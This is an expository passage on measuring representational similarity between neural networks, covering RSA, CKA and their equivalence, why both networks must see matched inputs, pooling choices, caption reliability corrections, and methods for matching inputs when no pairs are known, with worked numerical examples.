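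The whitened cosine allows for the fact that distances are not separate pieces of evidence. The cat–dog and cat–car distances both use the measurement of the cat, so noise in that measurement affects both. When the noise is independent across inputs and there are no true differences, two estimated distances that share an input have a correlation of 0.25, and two that share none have a correlation of 0. Put these correlations in a matrix V, and write d and e for the two lists of distances. The whitened cosine is

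$$\frac{d^\top V^{-1}e}{\sqrt{d^\top V^{-1}d}\;\sqrt{e^\top V^{-1}e}}.$$

In simulations modelled on three brain-scanning experiments, whitening made RSA clearly better at identifying the model that had generated the data, and often nearly as good as the theoretical optimum. Diedrichsen and colleagues concluded that there was no reason to use the unwhitened versions. In later tests on mouse recordings, whitening helped on average, but the unwhitened scores identified some brain areas better.

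### Drawing conclusions beyond the inputs shown

Suppose layer 5 of a network matches a brain region better than layer 3 does on 50 photographs. Researchers usually want to know whether that would hold for other photographs and other people. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) developed tests for this in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*.

Each person gives a separate score, so averaging over people is straightforward. Photographs need a different method because every distance involves two of them, so no single photograph has its own score. The researchers use a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw 50 photographs at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, and recompute the scores each time. The spread of the results estimates how much the scores would vary with new photographs. A repeated photograph has distance zero to its copy in both RDMs, so these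 entries have to be left out for the same reason as the diagonal.

Resampling people and photographs together overestimates the uncertainty. Let $s$ be the variance due to the choice of people, $c$ the variance due to the choice of photographs, and $e$ the variance due to measurement noise. The true variance is s + c + e. Resampling people alone gives about s + e, and resampling photographs alone gives about c + e. Resampling both gives s + c + 3e, which counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues combine the three estimates:

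$$2\big[(s+e)+(c+e)\big]-(s+c+3e)=s+c+e.$$

Ignoring the choice of inputs has a much worse effect. In one simulation, Schütt and colleagues built two models that were equally good across 1,000 inputs, then ran experiments with smaller random samples of those inputs. When tests accounted only for variation between people, the rate at which they falsely showed one model to be better grew with the number of people. It reached 60 per cent at 40 people, instead of the intended 5 per cent, because adding people made the result look more certain without making the sample of inputs more representative. Tests that also resampled inputs kept the false-positive rate below 5 per cent. The corrected variance estimate was accurate from about 20 people and 40 inputs.

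In studies of artificial networks, copies trained from different seeds can take the place of human subjects, so comparing many seeds on a single small set of images risks the same error. Resampling also extends a conclusion only to inputs like the ones sampled, and it doesn't remove confounds within them. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* warns that such confounds can produce high RSA scores by themselves.

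### The proof that centred RSA equals CKA

The whitened cosine for networks A and B is 0.991, the same as their CKA score. Diedrichsen and colleagues proved that the two measures are always equal with ordinary squared Euclidean distances, the linear kernel and independent noise of equal variance. Their group's RSA software computes the whitened cosine with the CKA formula because that avoids inverting V.

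Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, gave a simpler version that needs no whitening. It applies to any distances that come from a kernel by the rule

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

With the linear kernel, this is the squared Euclidean distance. In network A, the squared distance between the cat and the car is 5 + 5 − 2 × (−3) = 16.

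The theorem says that if both networks' RDMs come from their kernel matrices in this way, centring the RDMs and taking their cosine gives exactly the CKA score. A later summary, Williams, in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, omits the algebra for lack of space, but it takes only a few lines. Let k be the column of K's diagonal entries and **1** a column of n ones. The rule for the whole table is

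$$D=k\mathbf{1}^\top+\mathbf{1}k^\top-2K.$$

Now multiply by the centring matrix H on both sides. H subtracts the mean, and a column of ones minus its mean is zero, so H**1** = 0. The first two terms vanish:

$$HDH=Hk(H\mathbf{1})^\top+(H\mathbf{1})(Hk)^\top-2HKH=-2HKH.$$

In the same way, HEH = −2HLH for the second network. The cosine of the two centred RDMs is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(HDH\,HEH)}{\lVert HDH\rVert_F\,\lVert HEH\rVert_F}=\frac{4\,\mathrm{tr}(HKH\,HLH)}{2\lVert HKH\rVert_F\;2\lVert HLH\rVert_F}=\mathrm{CKA}.$$

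We can check this on the cat's row of D, which is (0, 4, 16, 20). Every row and column of D has mean 10, and so does the whole table, so centring subtracts 10 from each entry. The result is (−10, −6, 6, 10), which is −2 times the cat's row of K, (5, 3, −3, −5).

Mathematicians had already found a closely related result. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proved that distance covariance, a measure of statistical dependence computed from distances, is a case of HSIC. Williams thinks neuroscientists and machine learning researchers overlooked the connection because they rarely cite each other. The connection lets the two fields share results. For example, *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) analyses how recording only some of the neurons affects CKA, and its conclusions apply directly to centred RSA.

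### What centring changes

Centring lowers the cosine for the four pictures only slightly, from 0.995 to 0.991, but it can matter much more. An example is two networks with one neuron each, given the same three inputs. The neuron's responses are 0, 1 and −1 in network A, and 2, −1 and −1 in network B. The first input is midway between the other two in A, whereas in B the other two coincide and the first is far away.

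The squared distances, in the order 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, are (1, 1, 4) in A and (9, 9, 0) in B. Their uncentred cosine is

$$\frac{1\times9+1\times9+4\times0}{\sqrt{18}\times\sqrt{162}}=\frac{18}{54}=\frac13.$$

The centred RDMs are

$$HDH=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&-2&2\\0&2&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad HEH=\begin{pmatrix}-8&4&4\\4&-2&-2\\4&-2&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0, so CKA is 0. This is correct for linear CKA because the two neurons are uncorrelated across the three inputs. The uncentred score is positive because distances are never negative, so every list of distances has a positive average. Williams notes that the uncentred score cannot fall below 1/3 for any arrangement of three points in a plane.

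Pearson correlation subtracts each RDM's average distance, which is different from centring the RDM. On these three inputs, the Pearson correlation is −1, because the pair that is furthest apart in A is the closest in B. The same two networks score 1/3 with the plain cosine, which keeps all of the shared average, 0 with CKA, which keeps some of it, and −1 with Pearson correlation, which removes it. For the four pictures, the average distances contribute 2,133 to the numerator of the plain cosine, and the deviations from them contribute 651. In the whitened form of CKA, the average gets a quarter of the weight of the deviations.

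This remaining share of the average is one reason CKA scores are often high. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing the score with that of a null model in which all inputs are equally far apart. For network A, this null model has a CKA of 0.70, even though it contains no information about which pictures belong together. Compared with that baseline, 0.991 is still high, but a score of 0.75 would mean very little.

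Williams leaves open whether researchers should always centre RDMs. Centring makes a score of zero mean no relationship, but the centred score can't be negative for reversed arrangements, as Pearson correlation can. Williams suggests that RSA's tests can carry over to CKA immediately, but when Schütt and colleagues test a model against chance, they rely on scores that can fall on either side of zero. CKA scores can't be negative, so this test seems to need a different baseline, such as the scores after shuffling the inputs.

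### Where the equivalence stops

The proof relies on the cosine, so it doesn't cover rank correlations, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyse. In the examples, Spearman correlation is higher than CKA for the four pictures (1 versus 0.991) and lower for the three inputs (−1 versus 0).

The distance and the kernel also have to match. The correlation distance is half the squared Euclidean distance after we subtract each input's mean activation across neurons and rescale its activation vector to length 1. Its matching kernel is the correlation between two inputs' activations. Centred RSA with the correlation distance equals CKA with that kernel, but not linear CKA on the original activations. For A and B, this version of RSA gives 1, while linear CKA gives 0.991, because with two neurons the correlation distance discards everything except the animal–vehicle distinction. The kernel that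 matches unsquared Euclidean distances isn't the linear one either.

The CKA formula also includes the diagonal. An RDM's diagonal is zero before centring but not afterwards, when each entry on A's diagonal is −10. If a researcher centres the RDMs and then drops the diagonal out of habit, the score for the four pictures falls from 0.991 to 0.990 and no longer equals CKA.

*The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods for Hypothesis Testing* (2018) turns distances into similarities by subtracting each one from the largest distance. With this conversion, the debiased versions of HSIC and distance covariance differ by a small remainder. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change the remainder, so a permutation test gives the same p-value with either score.

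In practice, different versions of the comparison often lead to similar conclusions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used RSA with correlation distance and Pearson correlation to measure how similarly different people's brain regions responded to photographs of scenes. Across regions, these scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those from Spearman correlation and 0.91 with those from CKA. CKA raised the scores of a region that responds to objects and lowered those of early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's emphasis on a few dominant components. The paper used a debiased estimate of CKA, so the shift can't be attributed to centring alone.

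### Topological RSA and the RBF kernel

Topological RSA transforms the distances before comparing them. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) defines a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u. Distances below l become 0, distances above u become 1, and those in between increase linearly from 0 to 1. This emphasises which inputs are neighbours over exactly how far apart they are.

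Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, justifies this transform by how well the activity distinguishes two inputs. When two inputs are very close, noise makes them indistinguishable whatever the exact distance. When they are far apart, they are already almost perfectly distinguishable, so extra distance changes little. In tests on brain scans from 24 people and on 10 copies of a convolutional network, the transformed distances identified brain regions and layers about as accurately as ordinary RSA, even though the transform discarded a lot of detail.

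CKA with an RBF kernel does something similar. The kernel is $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\ell)$, where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. An input's similarity to itself is 1, so the rule for turning a kernel into distances gives

$$D_{ij}=2-2\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/\ell).$$

This starts at 0 and levels off at 2. In network A, the squared distances from the cat are 4 to the dog, 16 to the car and 20 to the truck. With ℓ = 4, these become 1.26, 1.96 and 1.99, so the difference between the car and the truck almost disappears. RBF CKA is therefore the same as centred RSA on distances transformed by a smooth version of the topological transform. The match is exact only for transforms that correspond to a valid kernel, and a transform with sharp thresholds may not correspond to one.

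## Why both networks must see the same inputs

CKA and RSA compare two tables entry by entry. CKA's numerator sums the products $(HKH)_{ij}\,(HLH)_{ij}$, and RSA pairs the distances $D_{ij}$ and $E_{ij}$ in the same way. These pairs are meaningful only if i and j refer to the same inputs in both networks. If row 2 is the dog in X and the car in Y, the score compares A's cat–dog similarity with B's cat–car similarity.

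The shared inputs are the only link between the two networks in the CKA and RSA formulas. Klabunde and colleagues accordingly define a similarity measure as a function of two representations of the same inputs. They list six kinds of change that might leave a measure's value unaffected, such as rotating or rescaling the activations. None of them reorders the rows, which correspond to the inputs.

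### Swapping two rows

Swapping the dog and car rows of Y in the four-picture example shows how much the matching matters. Both networks still respond to every picture as before, and only the order of B's rows is wrong.

| Score | Rows matched | Dog and car swapped in B only | Dog and car swapped in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.991 | 0.348 | 0.991 |
| RSA, uncentred cosine | 0.995 | 0.721 | 0.995 |
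| RSA, Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The swap turns B's animal–vehicle pattern (+, +, −, −) into A's size pattern (+, −, +, −), and B's size pattern into A's animal–vehicle pattern. The strongest pattern in each network now matches the weakest pattern in the other, so the numerator of CKA falls from 592 to 16 × 4 + 4 × 36 = 208. The denominator stays at 597.4, because B's table contains the same numbers in different places.

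Reordering both matrices in the same way has no effect. If P is the matrix that reorders the rows, K becomes $PKP^\top$ and L becomes $PLP^\top$. Since $P^\top HP=H$, the trace doesn't change. The inputs can therefore be in any order, as long as both networks use the same one.

Both networks must see the same individual inputs, not just inputs from the same distribution. Suppose a researcher shows network A 1,000 photographs and network B a different 1,000 from the same dataset. Both sets may contain the same proportion of cats, but photograph 17 could be a cat in one and a truck in the other. Even a network compared with itself this way would usually get a low score. The order of the second set is arbitrary, so the score is no more informative than one computed after shuffling the rows of Y. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses this shuffling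 to simulate two unrelated networks, because it removes the pairing without changing either network's activations.

The effect is just as clear in real networks. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small language models that each learned a single language, with separate vocabularies and training text. They gave each pair of models translations of the same sentences. Across 36 language pairs, linear CKA at the last layer averaged 0.70 when each sentence was in the same row as its translation. After they shuffled the sentences on one side, it averaged 0.15. (Chance agreement keeps the shuffled score above zero, by an amount that depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons.)

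### Images and preprocessing

For two image networks, the natural input to share is the original photograph. The networks may need it in different sizes, but each network's fixed resizing, cropping and colour adjustment can reasonably count as its first step, so both still receive the same photograph.

Many image networks train on randomly cropped or distorted pictures. If this random preprocessing stays on during the comparison, one network may receive a crop of a dog while the other receives only the grass behind it. *ReSi* tests whether similarity scores can distinguish networks trained with different amounts of distortion, but it records all their activations on the same undistorted test images.

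Both networks must see the same photographs, not just photographs of the same categories. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained some networks on 32-pixel images and others, which used the AlexNet architecture, on 224-pixel images. For AlexNet they collected new, larger photographs from the same ten categories. Copies of AlexNet can be compared with each other on these photographs, but comparing AlexNet with the smaller networks would not work because the same row would correspond to a different photograph for each network.

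### Tokens, words and whole texts

Different language models often split the same text into different tokens. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) gives the example of "pineapples", which is one token in one scheme but two, "pinea" and "pples", in another. If a researcher uses one row per token, the extra token moves every later row down by one, so the rest of the text is misaligned.

Token rows are therefore safe only when both models use the same tokeniser, as copies of GPT-2 do. Otherwise, one of two common solutions is to use a row for each word, averaging the activations of its tokens. For two models reading the same English text, the characters determine which tokens belong to which word. Zhou and colleagues also used word rows across languages, where they needed an automatic tool to match French words with their English translations. Any mistake by that tool puts a mismatched row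 in the comparison.

The other solution is to use one row for the whole text, which requires combining its tokens into one vector, called pooling. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, averages over tokens because a sentence and its translation do not correspond token by token. It rejects using only the last token, which it describes as unstable on short sentences.

Averaging activations across tokens and using only the last token's activations both have drawbacks in models that process text from left to right. An early token's activations can't depend on the words that follow, so averaging includes vectors computed from only part of the text. The last token's activations can depend on the whole text, but they come from a single position. One compromise is an average that gives later tokens more weight.

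BERT and similar bidirectional models have a special CLS token at the start of the input, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. This can be misleading. *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021) used activations from each layer of a multilingual version of BERT to match sentences with their translations. With the CLS token, accuracy was almost zero in the early layers. It improved in later layers, but averaging over all tokens still gave an accuracy about 0.3 higher. One likely reason is that training uses the CLS token only at the last layer, to predict whether one sentence follows another. A low similarity score between CLS vectors in an early layer may therefore show only that the model hasn't yet put much information in the CLS token.

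### How much pooling changes the score

Recent measurements suggest that pooling can matter as much as the choice of model. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared the language model Qwen3-14B with DINOv2, an image model that learned without captions. They used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The language model received each caption with an instruction to imagine the scene, and then wrote 128 tokens. Debiased CKA with the image model depended heavily on which tokens the researchers used:

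| Representation of the caption | Debiased CKA |
| --- | --- |
| Average over generated tokens | 0.41 |
| Largest value of each neuron over generated tokens | 0.35 |
| Attention-weighted average over generated tokens | 0.29 |
| Best single generated token | 0.29 |
| Average over prompt tokens | 0.18 |

The weights of both networks stayed the same throughout, yet the highest score is more than twice the lowest. However, a model can add information when it generates text. Given a caption about the closed Poolbeg power station, Qwen3 correctly added that the station is in Dublin, a detail missing from the caption. Another model wrongly placed it in Canada. When Wang and colleagues fed that second model's texts to Qwen3, averaging over more tokens at first raised the score and then lowered it. So the row for a caption can include correct or incorrect information that a model added.

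Averaging over generated tokens isn't always the best choice. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tried to match images to captions using only the arrangement of each set. This matching works better when CKA between the two sets is high. On three datasets with long, detailed captions, no method they tested worked reliably with Qwen3's averaged generated tokens.

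Zhou and colleagues' results also depend on the choice of row:

| Row | Matched | Shuffled | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Sentence, plain average | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Sentence, later tokens weighted more | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.) Part of the gap between word and sentence rows comes from chance agreement, which is higher for sentences, but most of the gap remains after subtracting the shuffled scores. This is plausibly because two languages can express the same overall meaning with words that correspond only loosely. The results support a claim about sentences more strongly than one about words, and a paper that reported only one kind of row would not show this. *ReSi* reports separate results for the token that a classifier uses and for the average over tokens.

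### Positions in an image

For a convolutional layer with c filters at h × w positions, there are three ways to arrange the activations for m images in a matrix:

| Arrangement | Rows | Columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattened | m | h × w × c |
| Positions as rows | m × h × w | c |
| Averaged over positions | m | c |

For 10,000 images and a layer with 16 filters at 32 × 32 positions, flattening gives a matrix with 10,000 rows and 16,384 columns. Treating each position in each image as a row gives over 10 million rows and 16 columns.

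The choice affects which networks count as the same. Take three images of a ball, which is on the left in one, in the middle in another and on the right in the third. Each network has a single filter that detects balls, at three positions. Network A's filter has activation 1 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere. Network B's filter does the same one position further right, wrapping around at the edge:

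| Ball | A: left, middle, right | B: left, middle, right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| middle | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| right | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

With flattened activations, CKA is 1, because B's columns are A's columns in a different order. With positions as rows, each network has one column of nine activations. The two columns have a correlation of −0.5, so CKA is 0.25. If we average over positions, every image has the value 1/3 in both networks, and CKA is undefined because the values don't vary.

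Flattening therefore ignores any rearrangement of positions, as long as it is the same for every image. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, object that this treats scrambled activation maps as equivalent to coherent ones, and they prefer to allow rotations among filters but not among positions. This requires position (3, 4) to be the same place in both networks, which may not hold if one network's activation maps are shifted relative to the other's. The shift that best aligned pairs of networks was usually close to zero in their tests, so using positions as rows seems reasonable for networks with the same grid. If the grids have different sizes, averaging over positions is the simplest option, although it discards all information about location.

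Vision transformers raise a similar choice, since they have a vector for each patch of the image and usually a CLS vector. In comparing DINOv2 models with language models, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the CLS vector, while *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) averages over patches.

### Class averages

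A row can also be the average of a network's activations for many inputs from one class. Averaging reduces noise, but the comparison then tests whether the networks arrange classes similarly, rather than individual images.

Mehrer and colleagues found that networks can agree much more closely on class averages than on individual images. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network from different seeds and recorded their activations for 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. They scored each pair of networks by the squared Pearson correlation between their RDMs. In the last convolutional layer, the average score was 0.44 for individual images and 0.88 for class averages with correlation distance, and 0.74 and 0.95 with Euclidean distance. The networks placed the classes in similar positions relative to one another but arranged the images within each class differently.

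Averaging alone can raise a score, so the researchers also averaged images in random groups. These groups scored significantly lower than the real classes, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 0.81. Averaging therefore does not fully explain the high agreement on classes, although the wide interval suggests that ten averages can agree quite well by chance.

In the four-picture example, averaging the animals together and the vehicles together gives rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in A, and (3, 0) and (−3, 0) in B, which removes the size information. CKA is now exactly 1, but it would be 1 for any two networks in which the two class averages differ, because two rows leave only one distance to compare.

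The inputs also don't have to match exactly if we compare class averages. The two networks could see different photographs of dogs, provided there are enough to estimate each network's average well. The conclusion then applies only to classes.

### Pairs that correspond only loosely

When researchers compare an image model with a language model, they pair each image with a caption. Captions leave out some details of the images and involve a choice of words, so the score depends on how well they describe the images as well as on how similar the networks are.

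Kutlu separates these two influences. Each caption's activation vector is the sum of a part common to all captions of the scene and a part specific to that caption. If the specific part is unrelated to anything in the image model, it adds nothing to the expected covariance between the networks, so CKA's numerator stays the same. But it does add to the language model's own variance, which increases the denominator. For linear CKA with many inputs, the result is

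$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\times A_x\times A_y,\qquad A_y=\frac{\lVert \Sigma_{\text{scene}}\rVert_F}{\lVert \Sigma_{\text{scene}}+\Sigma_{\text{caption}}\rVert_F}.$$

Here CKA* is the score for the common parts, and the two Σ matrices are the covariances of the common and caption-specific parts. $A_y$ is the reliability of the language side, and $A_x$ is the reliability of the image side, which is 1 if there is only one version of each image. If a language model had a single neuron and half its variance came from the wording of captions, $A_y$ would be 0.5, and the score could not exceed 0.5 even if the two networks' representations of the scenes matched perfectly.

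Kutlu estimated reliability from datasets with several captions per scene. For 16 language models on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, reliability ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. With those values, two models that both had a CKA* of 0.6 would score 0.14 and 0.48. Such differences in reliability can change which model seems most similar to the image model. On a set of 5,000 video clips, MiniLM, a small sentence model, scored 0.097 higher than the best of three language models with about 7 billion parameters. After correction for reliability, MiniLM scored 0.516, below two of the larger models, which scored 0.546 and 0.524. Much of its advantage came from giving similar vectors to different captions of the same clip.

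The correction does not remove biases that caption writers share. If everyone who writes captions tends to ignore the background, that tendency counts as part of the scene. CKA* therefore measures agreement with what captions typically mention, which may differ from what the image shows. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that averaging several captions per image also raises measured alignment.

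Looser pairing doesn't always change the ranking of models. Herbst and colleagues used a language model to shorten detailed captions to as little as a tenth of their original length. Scores fell, but the order of the model pairs stayed largely the same. They used a nearest-neighbour score and compared fewer language models in this test, so their result doesn't contradict Kutlu's. It suggests that rankings are more reliable than absolute scores when every model receives the same captions.

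When two language models read the same caption, its wording affects both, which raises their score relative to that of an image–language pair. Kutlu therefore gives the two language models different captions of the same scene when making this comparison. If the question is only whether two language models process the same text similarly, they should read the same caption.

### Checking that the rows match

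Mismatched rows don't cause an error, because the matrices still have the right shape. They typically occur when a data loader shuffles its inputs, or when a program sorts texts by length or skips a damaged file. The simplest protection is to save an identifier with every row and check that the two lists of identifiers are the same before computing anything.

Matching identifiers don't guarantee that both networks received the whole input. The text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models trained on images paired with text, accept at most 77 and 64 tokens, respectively. Herbst and colleagues split longer captions into pieces and averaged the results, because the encoders would otherwise have received only the beginning of each caption.

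Shuffling the rows of Y is a useful second check. If the score barely changes, either the rows were already mismatched or the networks have little in common on these inputs. A large drop shows that many rows matched, but not that all did. If a random share p of the rows is mismatched, each covariance between a neuron in A and one in B shrinks to about (1 − p) times its original value. Linear CKA adds up squared covariances, so with many more inputs than neurons, the score shrinks by a factor of about (1 − p)². Mismatching 10 per cent of the rows would reduce a score of 0.9 to about 0.73, still far above the shuffled score.

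If a file is skipped for one network, every later row is off by one. If this happens halfway through a randomly ordered list, the score falls to about a quarter. But if the list is sorted by class, most rows still line up with another image of the same class, and the score may stay high enough to hide the mistake. It is therefore safer to shuffle the inputs once and give them to both networks in that order.

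Extracting network A's representations again, using the program that produced Y, can catch the errors that remain. With A's own preprocessing, the result should equal X entry by entry, apart from rounding. Comparing the matrices directly is better than using CKA here because the neurons are the same, so even a small difference needs an explanation. Running one network twice with different batch sizes, sorting the rows by identifier, and comparing the results tests whether the program keeps its inputs in order.

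Mehrer and colleagues found that networks differing only in their seed were highly similar in the first layer and diverged in later layers. If such networks already score low in the first layer, it is worth checking the row order before concluding that they differ.

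## What can be done when no inputs are matched

If both networks are available and accept the same kind of input, the simplest solution is to give them the same inputs. This may be impossible if, for example, a researcher has only stored activations from a network that nobody can run any more, or has a set of photographs and an unrelated set of texts. The options then depend on whether any of the inputs are known to match.

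### A few known matches

Even a few matched inputs can serve as reference points, or anchors, for the rest. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace each input's activation vector x with its cosine similarities to the activation vectors of m anchors:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(x,a_1),\ \cos(x,a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x,a_m)\big).$$

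Position j in this list holds the input's similarity to anchor j in both networks, so a researcher can compare an input that only network A received with one that only network B received.

If the cat and the dog are the anchors in the four-picture example, the car becomes (−0.6, −1) in A and (−0.8, −1) in B, and the truck becomes (−1, −0.6) in A and (−1, −0.8) in B. A's car is closer to B's car than to B's truck, so two anchors are enough to match the other two pictures.

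The method assumes that the networks differ only by a transformation that preserves angles, such as a rotation. Moschella and colleagues tested it on FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of word vectors learned from different text, using 300 random anchors and about 20,000 shared words. For each word in one collection, they ranked the words in the other by similarity and recorded the reciprocal of the same word's rank. The average was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, where 1 means the same word always ranked first. With the original vectors, the average was 0. The overlap between each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two collections scored only 0.34 to 0.39 out of 1, so anchors can identify the same word in two networks even when its nearest neighbours differ.

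### Searching for the pairing

With no known matches, a researcher can search for the pairing that makes the two kernel matrices agree best. If P is a permutation matrix that reorders B's rows, the problem is

$$\max_P\ \mathrm{tr}\big(HKH\;P\,HLH\,P^\top\big).$$

Reordering the rows doesn't change the denominator of CKA, so the pairing that maximises the numerator also maximises CKA. Finding this pairing is a quadratic assignment problem. It is "quadratic" because P appears twice in the numerator, so whether A's cat should go with B's dog depends on where all the other pictures go. There are n! possible pairings: 24 for four inputs, 3.6 million for ten and more than 10¹⁸ for twenty. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly.

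Gromov–Wasserstein transport is a version for distances that also allows partial matches. Let D and E now contain ordinary distances rather than squared ones. The method looks for a table T that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-E_{kl})^2\,T_{ik}\,T_{jl},$$

where $T_{ik}$ is the amount of A's input i assigned to B's input k, and each row and column of T has a fixed total. Inputs that are far apart in A should go to inputs that are equally far apart in B. The two sets can have different sizes. If T must be a one-to-one pairing, this becomes a quadratic assignment problem too. Expanding the square shows that only the products of distances depend on the pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the highest uncentred cosine between the two RDMs.

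Known matches, or anchors, make the search much easier. *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) used 320 known image–caption pairs to match 500 other images with their captions. With the image model DINOv2 and a sentence model not trained on images, choosing the pairing with the highest CKA matched 66 per cent of the captions correctly. Comparing images and captions by their similarities to the same anchors matched 47.7 per cent, and guessing would match 0.2 per cent. CLIP, which was trained on image–caption pairs, matched 97.1 per cent. In a separate test, taking one anchor from each cluster of similar images instead of choosing anchors at random raised accuracy from 57.3 to 65.5 per cent.

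### Why the best pairing can be wrong

In the four-picture example, the highest CKA is 0.991, but four of the 24 pairings reach it:

| Pairing | A's cat | A's dog | A's car | A's truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | cat | dog | car | truck |
| Sizes reversed | dog | cat | truck | car |
| Animals and vehicles reversed | car | truck | cat | dog |
| Both reversed | truck | car | dog | cat |

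Three of the four pairings match every picture wrongly. The pictures form a rectangle in each network, and flipping a rectangle doesn't change the distances between its corners. A better search algorithm can't help, because the kernel matrices contain no information that distinguishes the four pairings. Knowing the correct match for a single picture (an anchor) would identify the right pairing, since only one of the four matches the cat with the cat.

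Exact symmetry is rare in real data, but near-symmetry is also a problem. If two pairings have almost the same score, small differences between the networks can give the wrong pairing the higher score.

### Why a maximised score is not a CKA score

Searching also inflates the score. Across all 24 pairings, the average CKA is 0.446. The search reports only the maximum, which is 0.991.

An earlier version of B shared only the size pattern with A and mainly grouped the cat with the truck. Its CKA with A was 0.027 when the pictures were correctly matched, but the search can reach 0.991 by relabelling B's pictures so that its main grouping looks like A's animal–vehicle distinction. A maximised score therefore measures whether the two sets of points have similar shapes, not whether the networks place the same inputs close together.

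More inputs don't solve this problem. Suppose that each network has one neuron, and that its activations are random numbers from the same bell curve. The search can pair A's highest activation with B's highest, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. With enough inputs, the maximised CKA will be close to 1, although the networks have nothing in common. (Reporting the best score over many pairs of layers causes a milder form of this inflation.)

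The usual check is to shuffle the rows of Y, but this cannot change the maximum here because the search already considers every order. A better test is to withhold some known pairs from the search and count how many it recovers.

### Comparing spectra

Some summaries avoid the pairing problem by describing each network separately. The most common is the spectrum, the list of eigenvalues of the centred kernel matrix. Reordering the inputs leaves it unchanged. The non-zero eigenvalues are 16 and 4 for network A, and 36 and 4 for network B. A researcher can compare the two lists with a cosine:

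$$\frac{16\times36+4\times4}{\sqrt{16^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+4^2}}=0.991.$$

The cosine of the two networks' sorted eigenvalues is at least as high as their CKA under any pairing of the inputs. It equals the maximum CKA when the best pairing lines up the networks' components in order of size. Very different spectra therefore rule out a high CKA on the same inputs, even if the order of the inputs is unknown.

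Similar spectra show much less, because the version of B that groups the cat with the truck also has eigenvalues 36 and 4, so its spectrum is just as similar to A's. Any number calculated from the spectrum has the same weakness. For example, the effective dimension $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ is 1.47 for A and 1.22 for both versions of B. These numbers can show that two networks use a similar number of dimensions, but not that they group the same inputs together.

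### Blind matching of images and words

Despite these problems, searching for the pairing sometimes works on real networks. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched image classes with class names without any known pairs. They averaged an image model's activations over the images in each class and a language model's activations over several phrases naming the class. They then searched for the pairing with the smallest Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

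With ten classes, they could check all 3.6 million pairings. Most of the image models did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. DINOv2 did best, correctly matching up to 80 per cent of classes on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent on a similar dataset with larger images. Maximising CKA instead gave comparable results.

The method needed the best pairing because a good one could still be mostly wrong. In one test on CIFAR-10, the best pairing matched every class correctly. A standard approximate algorithm closed about 85 per cent of the gap in distance between a random pairing and the best one, but it matched only 38 per cent of the classes correctly.

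For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues selected classes whose distances agreed well between the image and language models. Accuracy was often high for fewer than 40 classes. But selecting the classes required the true pairing, so these results show only that some well-matched sets exist. They don't show that a blind search would work on an arbitrary set. The algorithm could prove that it had found the best pairing for up to 40 classes. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so matching twice as many classes takes about 32 times as long.

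### Scaling up to individual inputs

Matching individual texts or images requires much larger sets. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate one text model's vectors into another's without matched texts. Each model embedded a different million passages from the same dataset of questions and Wikipedia answers. Training pushes the translated vectors to be indistinguishable from the second model's real ones, to preserve the dot products between texts, and to return to the original vectors when translated back.

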